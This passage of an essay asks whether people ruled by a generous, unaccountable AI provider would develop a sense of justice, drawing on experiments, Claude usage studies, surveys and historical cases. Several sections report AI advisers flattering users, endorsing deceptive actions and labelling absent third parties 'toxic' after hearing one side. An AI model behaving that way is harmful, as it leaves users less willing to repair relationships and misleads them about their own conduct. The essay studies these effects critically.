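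On average, participants gave 47 per cent of their units when there was no rule, 50 per cent when they could vote on the rule and 60 per cent when it was imposed. The average for voting includes the 63 per cent of voting groups that rejected the rule. In the groups that adopted it, people gave 59 per cent, almost the same as when it was imposed.

The vote did the most harm when the group rejected the rule. People then gave about one unit less than when there was no rule and no vote. The drop was larger among those who had voted for the rule, presumably because they concluded that the others did not mean to contribute. A provider that put a fair rule to a vote would therefore risk a rejection that left people less willing to cooperate than if it had never asked.

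In Switzerland, people had given 64 per cent under the chosen rule but only 38 per cent under the imposed one. The Chinese participants therefore differed mainly in how well they responded to an imposed rule. To find out why, Vollan and colleagues asked them about their values, including how far people should obey authority. The more a person valued obedience, the better the imposed rule did compared with the one chosen by vote. This was true of both students and workers, and no other value in the survey explained the difference.

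Participants who valued obedience highly gave about 1.8 units more when the rule was imposed than when there was no rule, whether they had voted for or against it. Those who valued obedience less gave about 1.5 units more if they had voted for the rule, but hardly any more if they had voted against it. Among these participants, supporters of the rule also gave more when their group had adopted it than when it was imposed, much as at Brown.

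Obedient participants who comply equally with a rule they favour and a rule they oppose are leaving the judgment to whoever made the rule, even if their contributions alone would make them look like the better citizens. Such deference is typical of Rawls's morality of authority, and these participants resemble the gardener who leaves the tap alone out of devotion. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that people cooperate less under imposed rules, but it does not show that they would develop a sense of justice under them. If anything, it suggests how a provider's subjects could follow every rule without having a sense of justice.

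The less obedient participants aren't necessarily more just, though. Someone who opposed the rule and gave nothing extra may have objected on principle or may have wanted to keep the money. A person with a sense of justice would sometimes comply with a fair rule after voting against it, because the others were complying. The experiment recorded how much people gave but not why, so it can't distinguish this motive from obedience.

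The experiment also can't show whether living under an unaccountable government made people value obedience. The participants answered the questions about values after playing the games, and the workers differed from the students in age, education and workplace as well as in their values. The workers also played with members of their usual work teams, which probably explains why they gave so much more than the students under every arrangement. If a lifetime under a provider did teach people to value obedience, the advantage of chosen rules might disappear within a few generations, and people who judged the provider by its subjects' cooperation would then not notice a problem.

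### Whether people return a machine's good will

None of these experiments shows how people would feel about the ruler, or whether they would respond to an AI's good conduct with the friendly feeling and guilt we would expect from Rawls's second law. *Algorithm exploitation*, a 2021 paper by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, reports nine experiments on how people treat a cooperative machine. Participants played simple games for money with either another person or an AI agent. In most of the games, they could gain by taking advantage of a cooperative partner.

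People cooperated less with the AI than with another person and took advantage of it more, but only when they could gain by doing so. Distrust cannot explain this, because they expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person. They reported feeling guilty when they exploited another person, but not when they exploited the AI.

Rawls's law seems to have held only in part here, since the participants recognized that the machine would do its part but did not reciprocate. One explanation is that they expected good behavior from the AI without seeing any good will behind it, much as we expect a vending machine to give change. Another is that a machine has no use for money, so a player who takes more than half may reasonably think that nobody has lost anything. In that case the players' lack of guilt would reflect a judgment about machines rather than a failure of reciprocity, and it might change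 if people came to believe that an AI had a good of its own.

An AI provider would also differ from the AI agents in these experiments, which were roughly the players' equals and could do nothing about being cheated. It would be far more powerful than Anna and would have supported her since birth. People may well feel more for a lifelong benefactor than for an anonymous partner, whether or not it is a machine. Or they might feel less, since someone who thinks the provider's wealth is limitless has little reason to feel bad about taking some of it.

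The result still points to a practical danger for fairness among neighbours. If Anna uses an unmetered tap, she takes water from her neighbours, but she may feel that she is only cheating the provider. People who don't feel guilty about cheating a machine might then cheat one another without noticing. The provider could reduce this danger by showing who goes short when someone takes too much. The danger would be smaller under a ruling group of humans, because people feel guilty about exploiting other humans.

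*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus and colleagues, 2025) compared people in the United States and Japan. Americans exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while Japanese participants treated the two much alike and reported similar guilt about exploiting either. The comparison shows that people can feel guilty about exploiting a machine, so human nature doesn't fix the American response, but two countries are too few to show which part of a culture makes the difference. Children who grew up with an AI provider might acquire the Japanese response, or a new one.

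If they didn't, Anna would lose one possible route to a sense of justice, in which gratitude to an AI leads her to treat the neighbours it cares for fairly. She would still have the route that starts with her family and the rowing club.

### AI advisers that take the user's side

AI could also affect that second route by advising people on their quarrels with one another. Such advice might change how willing they are to apologise and make amends, a willingness Rawls counted among the signs of association guilt.

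Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how flattering AI advice affects this willingness in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which first appeared in 2025. The eleven AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, in one of which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people whose answers did not flatter them.

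Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, put more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. A version of the study published in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, again found that they became less willing to make amends, even after a single conversation.

Suppose Anna misses her turn to wash the boats and a friend complains. In the past she would have gone home annoyed, talked to her husband, who also knows the friend, and probably apologised the next day. An AI that tells her she has every right to be tired would make that apology less likely. If everyone in the club had such an adviser, they might all feel wronged by each other, and the friendships that are supposed to help Anna develop a sense of justice would be weaker.

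People are sometimes right not to apologise, and an adviser that always told them to say sorry would be no better. Anna needs help seeing the quarrel from her friend's side. AI doesn't have to flatter, since the experiments compared flattering answers with answers from an AI that didn't. A provider could supply advisers that asked Anna how long her friend had waited in the cold. But people might like these advisers less, and a provider that measured its success by user satisfaction would be tempted to supply the flatterers.

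The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do soon after getting the advice, but someone who feels justified at first may apologise days later. They also didn't follow people who had relied on such advice for years. The effect could grow as people lost the habit of apologising, or fade as they learned to discount what the AI told them.

### From half an hour to a lifetime

A session at Brown lasted little more than half an hour, and a student could earn about $25. We can learn something from it about life under a provider only if we assume that the effect of choosing a rule persists after the novelty has gone. There is a little evidence that the effect outlasts the rule. In 2016, Kenju Kamei found that people who had helped choose a rule remained more cooperative in a later game where they had no vote, though that game came only minutes later.

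We would also have to assume that the participants resemble people who have grown up under a provider. The students at Brown had spent their lives in a country where people expect a say, and some of them may have cooperated less under the imposed fine because it disappointed that expectation. Their behavior is probably a better guide to how Anna's grandparents would have reacted in the provider's first year than to how Anna would react. In the Chinese results, people's response to an imposed rule varied with their beliefs about authority, and forty years of the provider's rule could change those beliefs. It could also change how guilty people feel towards machines, which already differs between Japan and the United States.

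The imposed rules in these experiments also came from experimenters or from a computer choosing at random. Nobody explained to the students at Brown why the fine was good for them, and the computer's random choice was not made for their benefit. A provider that gave its reasons, kept its own rules and had treated people generously for decades might get much more willing cooperation. On Rawls's account it should, at least from people who believed the arrangement was just. These experiments may therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of imposing a rule when the ruler is good.

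The hardest assumption to defend is that cooperation in a game measures a sense of justice. People can also contribute to a common fund out of obedience, a wish to look good, or trust in the others. A more revealing experiment would put groups under a generous rule-maker for several months, some with a say in the rules and some without, and then take the rule-maker away. The researchers could see which groups kept the fair rules, whether they extended them to newcomers, and whether anyone had objected earlier when the rule-maker treated an unpopular member unfairly. Even this experiment would last months rather than generations, and the participants would know they were going home at the end.

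## Usage records and surveys on deference to AI

The people in these experiments knew that researchers were watching, and they went home soon afterwards. Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask of AI when nobody has set them a task. We can search these records for early signs of something like Rawls's morality of authority, but we could easily mistake other kinds of reliance for obedience.

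Suppose a man has lent his brother money and the brother is late repaying it. The lender might use an AI as a tool to work out the interest. He might trust it as an expert on the law on loans. If he asks whether it would be wrong to insist on payment, and drops his claim only because the AI says he should, he is obeying it as an authority. If the AI can cancel the debt and neither brother can do anything about it, the AI is their ruler.

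Only the man who drops his claim because the AI says he should is following something like a morality of authority. But he can stop obeying whenever he likes by closing the chat window, and his obedience binds nobody else. To accept the AI as a ruler, he would have to accept that its decisions also bind his brother, who never asked for its opinion. Someone could therefore obey an AI in private life and be appalled at the idea of its governing, while someone else could want AI to govern because it is competent and never ask it for moral advice.

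### How often people hand their judgment to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations on the consumer site Claude.ai from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A small Claude model filtered out conversations where deference rarely arises, such as purely technical ones, and a larger Claude model rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales.

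One scale measured how far users treated Claude as an authority. The rating was "none" if they treated it as a tool or a peer, "mild" if they called it the expert in some field, "moderate" if they regularly put its judgment above their own, and "severe" if they treated it as a sovereign or a god. Another scale covered value judgments. A mild case was someone who occasionally asked what Claude thought, and a severe case was someone who might say "I only trust your ethical guidance". The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study, as shares of all 1.5 million conversations.

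| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Users treated Claude as an expert about sixteen times as often as they put it above themselves. The researchers examined the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe for authority, about 1 in 2,800. Even in these, users most often cast Claude as a mentor or adviser. In the next largest group, which the model had flagged by mistake, the roles were reversed and users made Claude call them "Master". Some of the others were role play. Probably far fewer than 539 people sincerely submitted to Claude.

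Very low rates like these are also sensitive to small errors. The researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's for 50 conversations. The two matched in 74 per cent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96 per cent. That is reassuring about common patterns, but a check on 50 conversations could easily miss errors that matter for rare ones. The model rated about 385 conversations severe for authority. If it had wrongly given that rating to 3 in every 1,000 of the conversations it analysed, about 330 of the 385 would be mistakes.

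The rates also make deference look rarer than it is. About 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where there is little moral judgment to hand over. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for users handing over judgments or actions, or for Claude encouraging false beliefs. The rates are also based on conversations rather than people, so someone who asks Claude for fifty recipes and one moral verdict adds fifty-one conversations to the total, only one of which involves a moral judgment.

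Many more people ask AI for advice than surrender their judgment to it. Anthropic later examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that around 6 per cent of them sought personal advice. Over half of those were about health or careers, and 12 per cent were about relationships. Asking an AI whether to take a job in another city is much like asking a well-informed friend, and most of these people presumably made up their own minds.

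### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations they classified as moderate or severe for handing over judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share of such conversations also rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether people were becoming more deferential or different people were leaving feedback.

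The ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its values and then regretted it. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. In the main sample, they found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell Claude.

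The researchers found no one in the main sample who had adopted a moral verdict from Claude and later recognised it as foreign to their own values. This may be because Claude's verdicts were mostly ones that users could stand by, or because someone who has handed over their moral judgment may have no separate view left to compare with Claude's. A provider could not rule out the second possibility by asking its subjects whether they were satisfied with its moral advice, because the most deferential would probably be among the most satisfied.

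AI companies partly train their models on what people prefer, so this approval could matter. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, and used a standard preference model, which scores answers as people might, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The chosen replies took over the user's judgment about as often as the rest. Training of this kind would not push an AI towards ruling people's private lives, or do much to make it return decisions to them.

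### Trust in chatbots and in elected representatives

Surveys seem to show much more deference than usage records do. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of online dialogue in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives and 37 per cent think AI could make better decisions on their behalf.

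The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports how far people trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests". This is narrower than the headline suggests, because a good adviser can act in people's best interests without governing them. People trusted family doctors even more than chatbots, and presumably few of them wanted their doctor to govern them.

It is also unclear how many people preferred chatbots to representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in a round with 1,052 people, "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot. This figure could come from separate ratings, with, say, 58 per cent of people trusting chatbots and 28 per cent trusting representatives. The share who trusted chatbots but not representatives could then be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent, depending on how many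 trusted both.

The project's ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, measured both trust in AI's competence and willingness to be governed by it. About 37 per cent again agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. But when the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them. At most about a tenth of those who thought AI could decide better therefore chose this option. Half wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision.

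The project also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8 per cent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, while 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. These people were willing to treat AI as an expert but not as a ruler, so they avoided what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. But about a third, a large minority for a provider to start with, did not rule out letting AI make the rules.

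The people in the ninth round were not typical of their countries. All had reliable internet access and had signed up to a site that recruits people for studies, and 67 per cent were under 35. Some analysts told The Washington Times (2025) that a growing number of young Americans think AI can run public systems better than human bureaucrats. If so, a sample this young should have been unusually open to AI government, which makes the 3.7 per cent more striking.

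### What people mean by human control

National polls in 2026 also found little enthusiasm for being governed by AI. In a poll of 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September, only 10 per cent had used AI, or planned to use it, to decide how to vote in the midterm elections (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer 2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans think AI can't make ethical decisions. In a survey of the UK and Japan, described in *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly against handing democratic decisions over to it.

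But "human control" is ambiguous. If a small group of people ruled through AI systems that obeyed them, the AI would be under human control and Anna would still have no vote. Polls about AI companies are more informative on this point. In the 2025 dialogues, 55 per cent of people trusted chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interests. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for these companies. People who support such standards seem to want accountability as well as human control.

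Many of them already feel they have no influence. In a May 2026 poll, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, Verasight asked 1,000 people how much of a say they felt they had in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. Almost half answered "not at all", and another 30 per cent answered "not much". Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, said in Fortune's story that he had no way to control where AI was going. That is close to the certainty that Mill thought would make people stop trying. But people who feel they have no say evidently still know what having one would mean, which Anna might not know.

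### Which findings bear on a sense of justice

Findings on deference to AI are relevant to the sense of justice when they show how people explain their guilt, react to a ruler's mistakes, treat strangers, or act if the ruler leaves. These responses help distinguish allegiance to principles from devotion to a ruler. Using a tool or believing an expert is not evidence for or against a sense of justice.

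People who handed over value judgments often asked Claude "am I wrong?" Someone who asks this may already be worried about having wronged another person, which is a good start, but what they do with the answer matters more. If Claude says that a friend had a fair complaint, one person will apologise because of the complaint and another because Claude said so. Summaries of the severe cases describe users accepting verdicts "without independent reasoning", which suggests the second motive. But Claude wrote these summaries, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that such descriptions sometimes "assume the worst".

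When users handed over value judgments, they most often asked about someone else in their lives, such as a partner. The most worrying finding is that in some conversations Claude called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and users rarely objected. The sect in Anna's town also lost its water without a chance to reply, and the devoted neighbours accepted it. But the users may simply have liked being told they were right. To distinguish devotion from enjoyment of flattery, we would need to know how often people accept a verdict against themselves. The flattery may also be declining, since Anthropic found half as much of it in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from the previous version.

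There is less evidence on the other two marks. The records contain little about how users treat strangers. They show that some people would struggle if Claude disappeared. About 1 in 2,500 conversations were rated severe for dependence, and some of these users were distressed at the thought of reaching a message limit. But this doesn't show whether they would stop following fair rules without Claude. Researchers could learn more by comparing how heavy and light users settled their quarrels during a long service outage.

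The clearest sign that people favour human decision-making on principle comes from the ninth round of the Global Dialogues. In every demographic group, at least 45 per cent agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected by them. This reason doesn't depend on AI being incompetent or unkind, so it would apply equally to a benevolent AI. But these people grew up where leaders at least claim to answer to the public, and they may have learned the reason there.

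### Free time and distrust

Deferring to AI in private might make someone a better citizen. If an AI plans Anna's meals and fills in her forms, she has more time to argue with the farmers about the flood wall. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation has lost nothing they need for judging what matters or acting on it.

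The ninth round gives some support for this, since 77.2 per cent said that an AI report on how a community decision would affect their own household would make them more likely to get involved. People often say they will take part and then don't, so the real increase would probably be smaller. Such a report might also teach people to argue for their own interests, unless it covered the farmers' households too.

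Anna loses no practice in fairness by letting an AI plan her dinner, but if she also lets it decide who was right in every dispute at the rowing club, she gives up the practice that would help her judge a dispute with the farmers. The moderate and severe ratings in the Claude study were most common in conversations about relationships, so some people are handing over the kind of judgment that Rawls thought they needed to exercise.

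People who say that AI would decide better may mainly be complaining about politicians. The idea was popular before today's chatbots existed, so its early supporters can't have been deferring to chatbots like these out of habit. In 2019, a quarter of Europeans surveyed preferred AI to politicians for making policy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). In 2021, researchers at IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an AI with access to their data. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that most Europeans supported this, although 69 per cent of people in the UK did not.

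Trust in government also depends heavily on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent, while the share among Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent (AP-NORC, 2026). In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, almost half of respondents said that one of the main reasons they stayed out of community decisions was that their view would change nothing. If this kind of disappointment explains most of the support for AI decisions, better or more responsive representatives could win people back. Anna's town has no representatives who could do that, and she has never known a government she could compare with the provider.

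## Populations ruled generously without accountability

Anna can't judge the provider against another government, but we can compare her with people who grew up under other generous rulers. Mill predicted that a good despot's subjects would become passive or demand a share of power. We can test this prediction against four populations: the citizens of the United Arab Emirates, the Guarani in the Jesuit missions of South America, the East Germans and the Bhutanese. All four had rulers that provided for them and that they had little or no lawful way to remove.

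### Emirati schools and the petition of 2011

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven small monarchies, most of which united in 1971. Oil pays for citizens' welfare, government jobs and tax exemptions, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, links to political acquiescence. According to CSIS's *Gulf Roundtable* (2018), just under 90 per cent of employed citizens work in the public sector. But citizens can't replace their rulers. The International Commission of Jurists' *Mass Convictions Following an Unfair Trial* (2013) explains that the rulers of the seven emirates form the country's highest council and choose the president from among themselves. In practice, their families control the courts and the legislature as well as the government.

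The rulers expect oil to matter less in future, so they want citizens who rely less on the state. They have tried to raise a more enterprising and public-spirited generation, partly by reforming schools to put less weight on memorising and more on critical thinking. Members of the ruling families visited the schools, congratulated the pupils and sent modern equipment. The political scientist Calvert Jones studied the results, most fully in *Bedouins into Bourgeois*.

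*Innovators…for the Nation?* draws on Jones's survey of 2,001 pupils in 2011 and 2012. Jones used a difference-in-differences design because reformed and ordinary schools might have had different kinds of pupils from the start. The design measures the gap between younger and older pupils in each type of school, then compares the two gaps. If the gap on some question were 15 percentage points at reformed schools and 5 points at ordinary ones, Jones would attribute the remaining 10 points to the reform. This method removes any constant difference between the schools, but it would give a wrong answer if the two gaps would have differed without the reform.

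The reform made pupils prouder of their country. It also made them much more likely to say that citizens have a right to a government job and less inclined to start a business, the opposite of what the rulers wanted. Jones thinks the pupils took their rulers' attention as a sign that they belonged to an elite. They came to expect more from the state but were no more willing to make sacrifices for it.

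The reform had a similar effect on their political views. Pupils at the reformed schools were more eager to take part in the country's decisions, but less likely to support political rights for everyone. Someone with a sense of justice would want others to have the same say he wanted for himself. These are averages, so the pupils who wanted a say may not have been the ones who cared less about other people's rights. Pupils may also have been wary of supporting political rights in a survey while the government was arresting people who demanded them.

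The reformed schools made pupils more tolerant and more interested in volunteering, so an unaccountable government can apparently encourage some concern for others. The pupils' reasons for volunteering are less clear. At a group of selective technical schools that Jones also studied, pupils had to do 100 hours of community work to graduate and received 500 dirhams a month for attending, plus extra for good discipline. The National's *Study shows which UAE schools have most motivated students* reports Jones's worry that outside rewards can crowd out a person's own motivation. She feared that the schools might be creating "a super-entitled citizen", though the head of the institute that runs them disagreed.

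The anthropologist Madawi Al-Rasheed, reviewing *Bedouins into Bourgeois*, objects that it overlooks about a hundred educated citizens whom the state had detained since 2011 for demanding political representation and civil rights. In March 2011, about 130 citizens had petitioned the president and the other rulers to let all citizens elect every member of the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, and to give it full power to make laws and monitor the government. In the text, reproduced in the Arab Organisation for Human Rights in UK's *Documented Trial of 94 UAE Nationals* (2013), the petitioners praised the president's "blessed efforts", described taking part in decisions as a tradition older than the state, and signed themselves "Your Sincere Sons".

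The petitioners wrote as devoted children, whether they were sincere or thought it safer to sound that way. But they asked for every citizen to have a vote, which a morality of authority would not lead anyone to ask for, and they sought no favour for themselves. Their concern for equality extended only to citizens, however. The petition did not mention the foreigners who make up about 90 per cent of the country's population, or its stateless residents.

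The authorities replaced the boards of several civic associations and stripped seven people of their citizenship. In 2013 they tried 94 people, several of whom had signed the petition, and convicted 69. Most of the detainees reportedly suffered torture or other ill-treatment. MENA Rights Group's *The "UAE84 case"* (2026) reports that most of the prisoners stayed in jail after completing their sentences. The state then tried many of them again without accusing them of any new offence, and by June 2025 the courts had imposed 67 life sentences.

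The 130 petitioners, out of roughly a million citizens, show only that some people raised under generous, unaccountable rule will object to it on principle. Other citizens may have kept quiet after those arrests because they were afraid, so we can't infer from their silence that they were content.

### The Guarani after the Jesuits left

From 1609, Jesuit priests gathered Guarani people into mission towns in what is now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. More than 120,000 people lived in these towns at their peak, around 1730. The priests taught children to read and write, trained adults in crafts and helped the towns defend themselves against slave hunters. Some Guarani sat on town councils, but they could not dismiss the priests, who had the final say.

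Opinions of the Jesuit missions have always varied. In *The Mission*, Felipe Valencia Caicedo (2014) quotes Voltaire, a fierce opponent of the Church, who admired the Jesuits for ruling "by mildness and instruction". He also quotes Pope Francis, himself a Jesuit, who said they left behind "many ruins".

Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767 because of political disputes in Europe, and they never returned to the area. Their departure could have been a good test, because how people act when a ruler leaves is one of the four marks that help distinguish allegiance to principles from devotion. But the best measurements come from people who lived about 250 years later.

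Valencia Caicedo found that schooling and literacy are still 10 to 15 per cent higher where the Jesuit missions stood, and incomes about 10 per cent higher. The Jesuits might have chosen the best places, so he also looked at missions that they founded but abandoned before 1659, mostly because of attacks by slave hunters. These had no lasting effect on income or schooling, and neither did nearby missions run by the Franciscans, another Catholic order, which put less emphasis on education and technical training. The long-term benefit therefore seems to come from what the Jesuits taught.

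In a World Bank blog post summarizing the research, Valencia Caicedo also reports results from a household survey and experiments in southern Paraguay. People in the old mission areas were more altruistic, more honest and more inclined to repay kindness than people elsewhere. They also believed more strongly that they could control their own lives, contrary to the passivity Mill expected. Greater religiosity did not seem to explain the differences.

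Rawls's three psychological laws depend on people returning good treatment, so it is encouraging that a century and a half of paternal rule did not destroy this tendency. But the people surveyed never lived under the Jesuits. Several other governments have ruled the area since, and Valencia Caicedo accepts that older power structures and local habits of collective action may have contributed to the results. The experiments also don't show how people would judge a ruler.

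In 1750 Spain agreed to give Portugal the land on which seven of the missions stood. Many of the Guarani residents refused to leave. Their leaders wrote to the Spanish governor, professing loyalty to the king but protesting that they had done nothing to deserve losing their homes. The residents then fought the Spanish and Portuguese armies, and lost. Like the Emirati petition, the letters combined devotion with an appeal to what the ruler owed his subjects. But the Guarani were defending their own towns, so we can't tell whether they would have done the same for strangers.

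### Dependence and protest in East Germany

The historian Konrad Jarausch called East Germany a "welfare dictatorship" because it combined care for its citizens with coercion. The state guaranteed jobs and provided cheap housing and childcare. One party held power throughout, and people could not vote it out or safely criticise it. After the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, they could not freely leave either.

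Most Germans had not chosen which side of the border to live on, so economists can treat the country's division as a kind of natural experiment. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. East Germans were more in favor of redistribution and state intervention, and their economic incentives did not fully explain the difference. It was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. The difference was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

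That now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still had a stronger preference for redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more and more slowly. Even people born after reunification showed signs of inheriting their parents' preferences. The comparison is imperfect because millions of people moved west before the Wall went up, and those who stayed may have had different views to begin with.

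A person can want redistribution out of a sense of justice, so these results don't prove that people who have depended on a ruler go on expecting someone to look after them. Rawls's second principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. If East Germans learned to value economic equality from a government that claimed to stand for it, they acquired something like the "corresponding" sense of justice in Rawls's third law. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions another possibility, that the schools indoctrinated them. We would learn more from how people justified their preference, and from whether they kept it when they had to pay for redistribution themselves.

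East Germans also judged their rulers while still living under them. In May 1989, small opposition groups watched officials count the votes in local elections. The government announced almost 99 per cent approval, but the groups had found many more votes against the official candidates than it reported, and they filed complaints under East German law. That autumn the largest opposition group, New Forum, applied for official recognition under the country's constitution. Crowds in Leipzig chanted "We are the people" at a government that claimed to rule in the people's name.

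The people who checked the votes were like Anna when she pointed out that the provider had skipped a step in its own procedure. They had nothing material to gain and could lose their jobs. Many who joined later probably also wanted other things, such as foreign travel or a West German standard of living. By the end of the year, some in the crowds were chanting "We are one people" and demanding reunification.

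As a population, the East Germans demanded a share of power and continued to expect the state to provide a great deal, so they don't fully match either half of Mill's prediction. Anna could likewise take her income from the provider for granted all her life and still deny that the provider had a right to the final say.

### Elections by royal decree in Bhutan

Bhutan, a small Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, comes closest to the standard case in how much people trusted their ruler. The same dynasty has held the throne since 1907, and for most of the following century the king made every important decision. The state provided free schooling and health care.

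Bhutan's fourth king gave up his power in stages. *Exploring Bhutan’s ‘Natural Democracy’* recounts that he set up district assemblies in 1981 and county assemblies in 1991, and handed the running of the government to his ministers in 1998. In 2001 he ordered the drafting of the country's first constitution. He abdicated in 2006, and Bhutan held its first national elections in 2007 and 2008.

Few of the Bhutanese king's subjects seem to have wanted democracy. According to Kaul, there was no popular movement for it, and a referendum on it would have failed. In *Democratization by decree*, Turner, Chuki and Tshering find most of the usual explanations for a country becoming democratic unconvincing in Bhutan's case. HeraldNet's *Residents of Bhutan are ‘reluctant democrats’* quotes a tour operator who thought it might be too early for democracy, since Bhutan had had five kings and "All have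 been good". A parliamentary candidate said democracy had been "forced on us".

About four-fifths of eligible voters nevertheless turned out in March 2008, which The Globalist's *Bhutan* (2008) attributes to the king's orders. People who vote because a beloved king tells them to are still following a morality of authority. Their reluctance was not necessarily servile, though. *Some Impact of Democratic Politics in Bhutan* explains that they trusted the king's wisdom more than the accountability of parties they had never tried, which was reasonable given the evidence they had.

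Turnout fell at the next elections, in 2013, as OAV's *Democracy Still Taking Root in Bhutan* reports. We would expect this if some people had voted in 2008 mainly to please the king. But in 2013 voters also removed the governing party, and they have done so at every general election since. Within five years of being reluctant to vote at all, the Bhutanese were holding governments to account without anyone ordering them to. They had some practice, having elected village leaders for decades.

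Trust in the king was much less universal than these accounts suggest. Around 1990 the government stripped many Nepali-speaking people in the south of their citizenship, and about 100,000 of them fled or were expelled. Southerners had held large demonstrations for their rights, so there was a popular movement of a kind among the people the state treated worst. They were in the position of the sect in Anna's town. Most other Bhutanese apparently went on trusting the king, as the devoted neighbours trusted the provider. Many may have known little about what happened in the south, since the country had no television and hardly any independent news.

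Critics quoted in openDemocracy's *Bhutan's unique democracy* (2008) call the king's reforms a "royal sham" meant to silence dissent and secure the monarchy's future. If they are right, the king was less generous than he seemed, but voters still gained a real power to dismiss governments.

### Where the protesters' principles came from

The Emirati petitioners, the mission Guarani and the East German vote-checkers all claimed that their rulers owed them something. If they could do this only because of foreign ideas, religion or serious mistreatment, their example may help little in predicting what Anna would do.

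Foreign events influenced the timing. The Emiratis wrote their petition within weeks of the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. Emirates Economist's *133 UAE activists call for direct elections* (2011) reports that they said they were responding to regional and international changes. East Germans had watched Poland and Hungary change first, and most of them could receive West German television. But large protests also took place in Dresden, where most people could not receive it.

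The protesters also found standards in their own countries. The Emiratis cited their 1971 constitution, and the East Germans used their government's laws and slogans. Foreign examples may have done more to convince people that change was possible than to teach them what was just. Anna has her grandparents' memories and the provider's published rules. But if the provider ruled the whole world, she would never see another population win the vote.

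Religion could help people by teaching them that there is a law above the ruler and by giving them somewhere to meet. ADHRB's *The Trial of the 94* (2015) reports that most of the Emirati petitioners belonged to al-Islah, an Islamist organisation. Its members might have favored elections partly out of ambition, because they expected to do well in them, but that doesn't explain why former officials and professors outside the movement would sign. In Leipzig, the demonstrations grew out of prayers for peace in a church, but most East Germans by then belonged to no church, so religion seems to have given many of the demonstrators a place to meet rather than their beliefs.

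A religious origin wouldn't disqualify a sense of justice, since in Rawls's overlapping consensus people can reach the same principles from their own faiths. The provider lets people worship as they like, so Anna's society could contain congregations that teach a standard higher than the provider's will. The sect might be better prepared than the rowing club to say that the provider had done wrong.

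A more serious problem with applying these cases to Anna is that the people in them had grievances. East Germans lived with shortages, travel bans and rigged elections, and the Guarani were about to lose their homes. Even in the UAE, the state had already detained some reformers, dismissed them from their jobs or banned them from travelling, according to the Arab Organisation for Human Rights in UK. The Bhutanese majority had the fewest grievances and made the fewest demands. This suggests that a ruler who treated everyone well would hear few demands for a vote.

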